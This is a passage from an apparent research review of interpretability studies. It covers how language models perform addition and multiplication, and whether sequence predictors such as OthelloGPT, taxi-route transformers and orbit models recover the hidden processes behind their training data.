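Of the 3,200 neurons, 91 percent matched at least one rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose. If a rule covered 1,000 problems, at least 600 of them had to be among the 1,000 on which the neuron contributed most. Researchers also made the list of rules by looking at plots and naming what they recognized, a limitation that Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge. Neurons that the method could not classify may follow rules that people find hard to describe.

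### How overlapping rules produce one answer

For 226 − 68, the neuron for answers from 150 to 180 is active, and another neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get higher scores from both neurons. Suppose a third rule, invented here for illustration, raises the scores of answers from 130 to 160. If each rule adds one point, 158 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. No single rule picks out 158, and none involves borrowing from the next column.

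The example also shows why losing one rule usually doesn't produce a wrong answer. Without the third rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, but a real circuit has many overlapping rules, so losing one mostly just narrows the correct answer's lead. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent. For addition, accuracy after disabling was 56 percent on covered problems and 86 percent on others. Accuracy on the other problems also fell, perhaps because one neuron can be part of several rules.

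A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Using only the two numbers and the correct answer, the group listed the rules that each problem satisfies, then disabled neurons that follow those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they disabled the same number of neurons for rules the problem doesn't satisfy. In Pythia, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules can therefore be used to predict which neurons the model depends on for each problem.

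Many of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors probably occur because the neurons whose rules match a problem raise the correct answer's score only weakly. On average, problems it got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. The mistakes therefore don't come from having too few rules.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their roles to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the rules' contribution. Disabling the relevant neurons ruined accuracy at every stage, so the rules did not appear to have replaced an earlier method. Nor did a general algorithm take over late in training, as one does when a small network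 groks modular addition. But Pythia still adds badly at the end of its training, so we can infer little from this about a model that adds well.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began by studying how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With some instructions in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98 percent.

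They ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in its activity. Some components repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and another part rose steadily with the number. They added a period of 100 and described each number $a$ by nine values: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

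Each period places the numbers around a circle, and adding the part that increases steadily with the number turns the circle into a helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the first number is six-tenths of a turn round the dial with period 10, and the second is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the dial with period 100, 0.36 of a turn plus 0.59 makes 0.95, the position for 95. Neighbouring answers are 36 degrees apart on the first dial but only 3.6 degrees apart on the second, so the second gives the rough size of the answer but is poor for its last digit. The part of the representation that rises steadily with the number distinguishes 95 from 195. Kantamneni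 and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name for the rotation that Nanda and colleagues had found in small networks.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the helix's approximation of the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. The helix, with only nine values, raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's full representation of the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect. This is strong evidence that the helix carries most of the information GPT-J needs for addition. For whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix had less effect than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size.

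They also worked out where the steps happen. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 combine two helices into one. They suspect these layers use the usual trigonometric identities, but a collection of narrow rules with the same result would also fit what they saw. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models.

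### One path for the size, another for the last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6".

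For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They keep the original model's attention patterns and add correction terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. They then remove weak connections, which leaves a diagram of the main steps. Because the diagram describes the substitute, they test it by suppressing or strengthening the same features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts. They estimate that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes.

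For 36 + 59, the diagram has two main paths. In one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

A child who adds in columns gets 15 from the units, writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens. Claude uses a rough estimate of the sum instead of carrying, and gets the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Textbooks explain addition this way, and Claude probably learned the explanation separately from the skill.

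The feature for 6 + 9 works like one entry in a table of one-digit sums. A network of this kind needs such intermediate steps because a single feature that is active whenever a weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold can't pick out exactly the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the two digits. Suppose such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so they have the same combined size, and at least one of them must pass the threshold too. The feature is therefore also active for a pair that doesn't add up to 5.

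Lindsey and colleagues then found the 6 + 9 feature active in ordinary text that doesn't look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model expected an end time at minute 45. It was also active in a column of rising costs and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the group replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. These results are evidence that the addition features aren't just a trick for prompts with a plus sign.

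The same features can also compute one step in a longer calculation. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows and use the 9 to reach 27.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same calculation in different terms. A neuron for "the answer ends in 8" picks out one position on the dial with period 10, and a neuron for "between 150 and 180" picks out a stretch of the steadily rising part. Claude's two paths divide the calculation in the same way, with one estimating the answer's rough size and the other computing its exact last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already reported a similar division, in which slowly repeating components approximate the size of the answer and quickly repeating ones determine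 properties such as whether it is odd or even.

The descriptions don't match completely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J needed only 1 percent of its neurons to complete 80 percent of prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values calculated from the helix kept about three-quarters of that performance. Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features are only part of the mechanism, since many rules of other kinds also contribute.

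In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected the neurons to the helix. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could have moved six places around it. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's feed-forward neurons. These neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum modulo one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron that seems to follow a narrow rule when viewed alone is therefore part of its cluster's more general calculation.

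The group tested this by moving activity from one prompt to another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, activity from the August question made it answer a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. When the model got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, this method still recovered the correct sum (30 here) 63 percent of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. The same neurons also handle weekdays and hours.

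Feucht and colleagues had to make the signals ten times their normal strength to change the model's answers by moving the dials directly, which suggests that the dials are still not the whole mechanism. A helix alone is also poor evidence of a shared method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic representations of numbers turn up in all kinds of language models, while finer details depend on the training data, architecture, tokenization and optimizer.

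The remaining disagreement is largely over the word "algorithm". Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from general text, whereas Nikankin and colleagues conclude that they use neither robust algorithms nor memorization. Reuse supports the first description, since the same few neurons add numbers, months and hours, and one entry in Claude's table helps to date a journal. But reuse is limited in Llama 3 8B, where about 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation, even though the methods taught in school for addition and subtraction are nearly the same.

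There are 90,601 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 300, or about 45,000 if order doesn't matter. Llama 3 8B gets nearly all of them right with about 3,200 neurons, most of which follow rules that apply to many sums. This is far more compact and general than storing every answer. But column addition handles numbers of any length with 200 table entries, and it includes a carrying step that none of these research groups found in the models. "Bag of heuristics" seems a fair name for the mechanism, though the heuristics are highly organized and cover almost every case in their range.

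### Longer numbers without written working

These experiments used only numbers short enough to be a single token, so they don't show what happens with longer ones. Longer numbers take several tokens, and the model has to write the first digits of the answer before the last ones, even though carries go from the last digits to the first. The model runs one forward pass per token, so a longer answer takes several passes even without written working.

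Models have some of the mechanisms needed to do arithmetic column by column. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for the units, tens and hundreds in base models including Llama 3 8B and 70B. These models receive a number such as 147 as one symbol, so the network itself must separate the digits.

Carrying is the weak point in how language models add. Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann found in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that models anticipate carries by looking ahead only one digit. This usually works for adding two numbers. If the digits in the next column add up to 10 or more, the column will produce a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, it won't. The carry depends on columns further to the right only when the total is 9, which happens in 10 percent of columns if the digits are random.

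With four numbers, the next column can receive a carry of up to 3, so a column whose total ends in 7, 8 or 9, as 30 percent do, leaves its own carry uncertain. In one of the researchers' examples, 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the hundreds add up to 7 and the tens to 9, which suggests an answer in the 700s. But the units add up to 18, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 8, so the answer is 808. The researchers found that models fail exactly where one digit of lookahead isn't enough.

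Larger models have the same difficulty with much longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 pairs of numbers to add at each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some of these models can reason before they reply, so the results may overstate how well they add without any working. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. Their successors may do better, although Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

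Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9 percent of GPT-5's. One was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by one or more places. Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted numbers by three digits and the Gemini models by one, probably because of how each model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, was more accurate when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three.

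The other was a wrong carry where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. These mistakes looked largely independent. If the chance of a mistake at each such column is $p$, a sum with $n$ of them has no carrying errors with probability $(1-p)^n$. About 19 percent of columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 100-digit sum about 19. With a 5 percent chance of a mistake at each, the model would get all the carries right in 81 percent of 20-digit sums and 38 percent of 100-digit sums.

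This pattern looks more like a method that works in every column but is unreliable in borderline cases than like a collection of rules that stops working beyond a certain length. A rough estimate of size would fail in the same way, since it is least reliable at distinguishing 9 from 10. But Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the connection is a guess.

The number of carries is also a poor guide to difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a model at three stages of its later training, combining answer-only prompts with prompts that let the model reason in writing. Accuracy was between 97.7 and 99.6 percent on two-digit numbers and lower on four-digit and six-digit ones. It was at least 96.8 percent on problems built to have long chains of carries, but only between 65.6 and 73.8 percent on another set,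 labelled "carry-distractor". Column addition handles both kinds of problem with the same steps, so a model that followed it should not show such a gap. The long chains may be easier because they are more regular.

Rules of thumb fail sooner in multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but a middle digit depends on many pairs of digits and the carries between them. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng et al., 2026) found that models do worst on the middle digits. Models first learn shortcuts that use few input tokens and later add more complicated ones, as the greedy account of training predicts. The paper concludes that models never learn the multiplication algorithm itself.

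A model can fail at multiplication even when it is large enough to do it. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. When the researchers also trained the network to track running sums internally, it reached 99 percent accuracy without writing out any steps. Training on the answers alone had not led it to a working method.

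## Whether predictors recover the hidden process behind a text

Unlike the answer to a sum, which depends only on the digits in front of the model, most text also depends on things it doesn't state, such as where the pieces stand in a game or how much the writer knows. The superhuman-prediction argument relies on Sutskever's idea that learning to predict text means learning the processes that produced it. Nobody can check this directly for web text, because the processes behind it have never been fully described. Researchers have instead trained networks on sequences from processes they know exactly, then looked for those processes inside the networks.

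### A board that the move list never mentions

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a straight line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The lists did not include the rules, the discs' colours or which squares are neighbours.

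After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorized games can't explain this. The group picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 percent.

To test whether the network tracked the board, the researchers separately trained a probe, a small classifier that reads facts from the network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7 percent of squares wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so the improvement came from what the network had learned.

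A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's resulting top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the edits. The edits worked just as well for boards that can't arise in a legal game. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on its representation of the board.

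A simpler probe, which could only take weighted sums of the activity, always got at least 20 percent of squares wrong. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the reason in 2023. The network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and the simpler probe works well with those labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this is a natural way to describe the board, because the network has to predict moves for both sides in turn. To work out whether a disc is black, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. That combination is an exclusive or, which no weighted sum can compute.

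The result holds for other models too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

Ruis and colleagues found that the documents that most helped language models with mathematics often explained the method. Lists of Othello moves, by contrast, don't describe the board, so a model that worked out the board from them is a small but clear case of a predictor inferring something that isn't stated in its training data.

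### Local rules that add up to a board

A network could compute the board with one general procedure for flipping discs, or with many separate rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found mostly separate rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's from the next player's point of view. An earlier neuron switches this neuron off if B4 is empty. The rule doesn't extend to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because an occupied square may hold a disc that the move didn't flip. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

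The network also chooses its moves with local rules. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 patterns, each a straight line running from the chosen square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. In three of the later layers, neurons that each respond to patterns for a single move detected 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers reduced the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average, probably because other neurons did a similar job. Some neurons respond to how far the game has gone, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

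*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested, as a best guess, that the whole network is a bag of independent heuristics, though it could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. A commenter on the post objected that any fast parallel computation would look like this. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops through the squares and directions. If a network ran all those checks at once, the program would look like hundreds of unrelated local tests. The commenter proposed asking instead whether a short description generates the whole list of rules.

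The 1,036 patterns have a short description, since applying the definition above to every square, direction and length gives exactly that number. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* similarly describes flips with a single template, which specifies a direction, a number of discs and the square at the end of the line. But this doesn't show that the network uses the short description, because training could have produced each rule separately. A better test would be to remove every game containing a particular pattern from the training data and see whether the network still handles that pattern. Removing one opening doesn't test this, because the same patterns occur in games that begin differently.

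The network also can't run the most obvious algorithm, which is to update the board after every move, because that takes up to 60 steps in sequence and the network has eight layers. It can't reuse the finished board from the previous move either. If the board is complete only after layer 5, the network can't use it until layer 6 at the next move, too late to help layer 5 compute the new board. The network therefore has to work from partly finished information, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that. One commenter thought the result might be close to the best that the architecture allows.

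So the mechanism claim seems largely correct for this network, but the local rules together produce an accurate board that the network uses. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* suggests that one could call this a world model built from heuristics. It adds that the heuristics would still matter in more complicated settings, where they would help explain the model's mistakes.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

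Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one in seven, whatever moves have been played, predicts a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are seldom full.

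The group then trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The starts and destinations came from real taxi trips, and the researchers generated the routes. Some were the shortest paths, some were the shortest paths after random changes to the distances to imitate traffic, and some were random walks.

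The models did extremely well by the usual standards. Nearly all of their turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests. The compression test compares two routes to the same intersection, on the way to the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same ones after each. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability above 1 percent after the second. A single turn that missed this threshold counted as failing the test.

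The distinction test compares two different situations by finding the shortest series of turns that are possible in one but not the other. Precision is the share of the differences the model implies that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model captures.

The researchers also tested detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

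| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) | Trips completed without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Finally, the group drew the map that each model's routes implied. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even the model trained on random walks produced a map full of streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers scattered errors over correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were probably not just occasional slips.

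That model performed better than its map suggests, though. It still reached the destination on 97 percent of trips when the researchers replaced half of its turns. Its compression score of 0.50 is also less bad than it looks. If each of the 30 continuations is 50 turns long, a model passes only if all 1,500 turns agree. One mismatch in about 2,200 turns would be enough to fail half of the tests.

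The two models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, could plan routes very well but could not recover from a wrong turn, which is what we would expect from a collection of rules for common situations.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of moves with other legal ones, the first network completed 97 percent of games legally and the second only 5 percent. The championship network trained on at most about 140,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so it may have had too little data. But the amount of data can't fully explain the taxi results, because the routes with altered distances outnumbered the plain shortest paths by ten to one, and training on them did not produce a better map.

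A more likely explanation is that purposeful behaviour leaves much of a process unseen. A driver who always takes the best route never shows what happens after a wrong turn. People mostly write with a purpose too, though the web records many of their mistakes, including failed repairs and bad arguments that somebody then corrects.

### Orbits with and without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses, long before Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. When it predicted one step ahead,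 its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

The group then gave the network the true force on each planet at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and trained it to fill in the rest. A network that already computed forces should have found this easy, but its predictions were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The correct formula is

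$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's formula every time.

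That comparison is a little unfair. A small planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, which is one of the three quantities in the formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's motion, and the network again failed to recover the law. Their conclusion that it hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics therefore seems sound.

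They also gave the transformer small artificial tasks in Othello to test whether it treated games that lead to the same board alike, and games that lead to different boards differently. Training on Othello moves barely changed its score on the first test and lowered its score on the second. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves, which suggests that it had learned just enough about the board to choose a move.

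But the test is harsh because the researchers assigned labels to boards at random. Even a network that represented every square correctly would tend to give nearly identical boards the same label, even when the assigned labels differed. On a more natural task, deciding which colour had more discs, the network that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. Training on moves had taught the network something about the board that it could reuse.

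In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit result partly to the way the original researchers had turned positions into tokens. The researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training two neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two random words. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network represented only roughly which intervals were close together. Without accurate positions, it couldn't compute distances or a force that depends on them.

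Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. The activity of a network given 100 earlier positions encoded the ellipse almost perfectly, including its length and width, but the network still didn't compute the force precisely. A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

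The physics explains why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_i}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $GM$ sets the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to compute that pull to predict well, while one with a hundred positions can extend the ellipse. The network with more context also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out their errors.

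Training on prediction therefore favors the description of a process that predicts best, which need not be the one that explains it. The network with the long context had found a real regularity in the data, Kepler's description of orbits, but not the forces that explain it. Liu and colleagues speculate, but didn't test, that such a network would fail in situations unlike its training data, where a network that computed forces would succeed.

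A law of gravity is of little use to a network trained only on data about planets. The same law helps predict web text about tides, comets and falling apples, so the reasoning of Huang and colleagues implies that a network trained on such text benefits more from learning it.

But a model that has read about a law won't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a series of 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun but didn't identify the forces as forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other points were poor, although all three had surely read Newton's law many times. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

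### Beliefs about a hidden state

An observer who knows exactly how a process works may still have to infer what state it is in. Suppose an expert and a novice share a keyboard. The expert's sentences are correct 90 percent of the time and the novice's 30 percent, and after each sentence they have a 20 percent chance of swapping places. A reader sees only whether each sentence is correct. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that produces visible signals from an unseen state, which changes at random with probabilities that depend only on its current value.

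The best possible reader keeps a belief $\eta$, which lists the probability of each state, and updates it after every sentence. The update uses a table $T$, whose entries give the probability that the current writer produces a correct sentence and a particular person writes the next one. For the expert writing correctly and staying at the keyboard, that is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The whole table, with the expert first, is

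$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.72 & 0.18\\ 0.06 & 0.24\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the reader starts with no idea who is writing, a correct sentence changes the belief to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta T}{\text{sum of the entries of }\eta T}=\frac{(0.39,\ 0.21)}{0.60}=(0.65,\ 0.35).$$

The reader now thinks it 65 percent likely that the expert will write the next sentence. The chance that this sentence is correct has risen from 60 percent to 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3, or 69 percent. If it is correct, the probability that the expert will write the following sentence rises to 71 percent. This probability never exceeds about 74 percent, however many correct sentences appear in a row, because the two writers may have swapped after the latest one.

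Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs inside a small transformer. They trained it on sequences from a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, and in this process the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then found the plane in the network's 64-dimensional activity that best matched these beliefs. On that plane, the activity traced out the fractal.

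Fitting a plane to so many dimensions could produce a pattern by accident, so the researchers ran two checks. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the plane to 20 percent of the data and plotted the other 80 percent.

A second process produces two random bits and then their exclusive or. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network that discarded it could not predict the third. A network that represented only its next prediction would represent many different beliefs identically. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the optimal beliefs closely ($R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and differences in the next prediction much less closely (0.31).

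This is the best evidence for Sutskever's idea in a setting where the process is known. The network never saw the hidden states, but it represented how likely each one was. A perfect predictor needs this information in some form, so part of the result had to happen. It is more surprising that a weighted sum is enough to recover the probabilities.

The geometry doesn't show how the network computes the beliefs. The network doesn't have to apply the update one token at a time, and a transformer with few layers can't do so over a long sequence. Older tokens usually matter less, so a calculation that uses only the most recent ones can come very close to the right belief.

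### Language models on unfamiliar processes

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model predicted each token from a weighted sum of recent ones. Its learned weights were almost identical to those of the best such predictor that uses the last eight tokens.

The group's main experiments used 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all pretrained on ordinary text. Each prompt was a long sequence from a hidden Markov model with four states. The researchers varied how predictably the state changed, how noisy the signals were and how many different signals there were, which gave 75 configurations. The language models had no further training, so they had to work out each process from the prompt.

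As the prompts grew longer, the models' predictions usually approached those of an ideal observer who knew the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models regularly did better on this task than classical algorithms designed for it.

The group compared the models with several known methods:

- A linear n-gram method adds up separate contributions from each of the last few signals.
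- A nonlinear n-gram method gives every combination of recent signals its own weight.
- A spectral method counts how often single signals, pairs and triples occur, and uses the counts to keep a running belief about the hidden state.
- The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the probabilities of the whole hidden Markov model by repeated improvement.

No method matched the language models in every configuration. The group ruled out Baum–Welch because its predictions improved quite differently as the prompt grew. The other three methods each came close in some conditions.

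To find out which of these the models use, Dai and colleagues examined Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers. Using a probe, they could read the ideal observer's belief from the model's activity, and the points again formed a fractal-like pattern, though a noisier one than in the small transformer. They then copied parts of the activity from one sequence to another to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

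Information about the last signal alone was enough to steer the predictions when signals were clear and the hidden state changed quickly. It had essentially no effect when signals were noisy and the state changed slowly, although a probe could still read it. A representation based on the last four signals worked much better and was the most effective of those the group tested across both conditions.

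The copying experiments also show that a probe can be misleading. In the slowly changing process, the belief was readable in the first three layers of Qwen, but replacing the activity there did not redirect the predictions. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, the belief was also readable, but even replacing all of a layer's activity at the relevant position did not redirect the output.

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use short-window approximations even where combining evidence over a longer window would lower the loss. In the slowly changing process, the hidden state's influence on its own future shrinks by about a tenth at each step. About two-thirds of it remains after four steps, so older signals are still useful. This supports the sceptics' view that networks learn approximate inference and leave some avoidable error. But the approximation can adapt to an unfamiliar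 process without further training and can beat expert-designed methods, which counts against the ceiling claim.

### Working out who is writing

According to the superhuman-prediction argument, a predictor has to infer who is speaking. In the terms of the keyboard example, an author is usually a hidden state that never changes. If the expert and the novice never swap, each correct sentence triples the odds that the expert is writing (0.9 divided by 0.3), so four correct sentences multiply them by 81. Weak clues about a stable trait add up quickly over a long text, and a model that combines them could detect a trait that a casual reader would miss.

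The models in these experiments can infer hidden states well enough to make this plausible. The closest direct evidence comes from chess. Dai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity encodes the players' ratings. But a player's rating affects almost every move, whereas a writer's profession or motives may affect only scattered parts of a text. None of the experiments above compares a model's guesses about a writer with a person's, so they don't show that predictors guess better than people.

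### What toy networks leave out

Small networks trained on one game or one kind of orbit are probably more like bags of heuristics than large language models are, for two reasons. The Othello network has 25 million parameters, which is a lot for such a simple game and gives it room for thousands of separate rules. It is also trained only to predict Othello moves, while a language model can reuse a general method across many subjects. But the toy settings make the hidden process easier to recover, since web text contains nothing like 20 million clean examples of a single process with fixed rules.

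Researchers can tell whether a network has recovered the true process only if they know that process. They can meet this requirement with large models as well as small ones by putting a known process in the prompt, as Dai and colleagues did. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about how three people are seated in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently only 21 percent of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but it was far larger than the taxi models and, like them, combined good answers with an inconsistent picture of the situation.

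A harder problem is that people already understand every process in these experiments. The superhuman-prediction argument is about regularities that people have missed. If a model recovered one of those, researchers would have no correct answer to compare with its internal activity, and would have to judge the model by whether its predictions came true.

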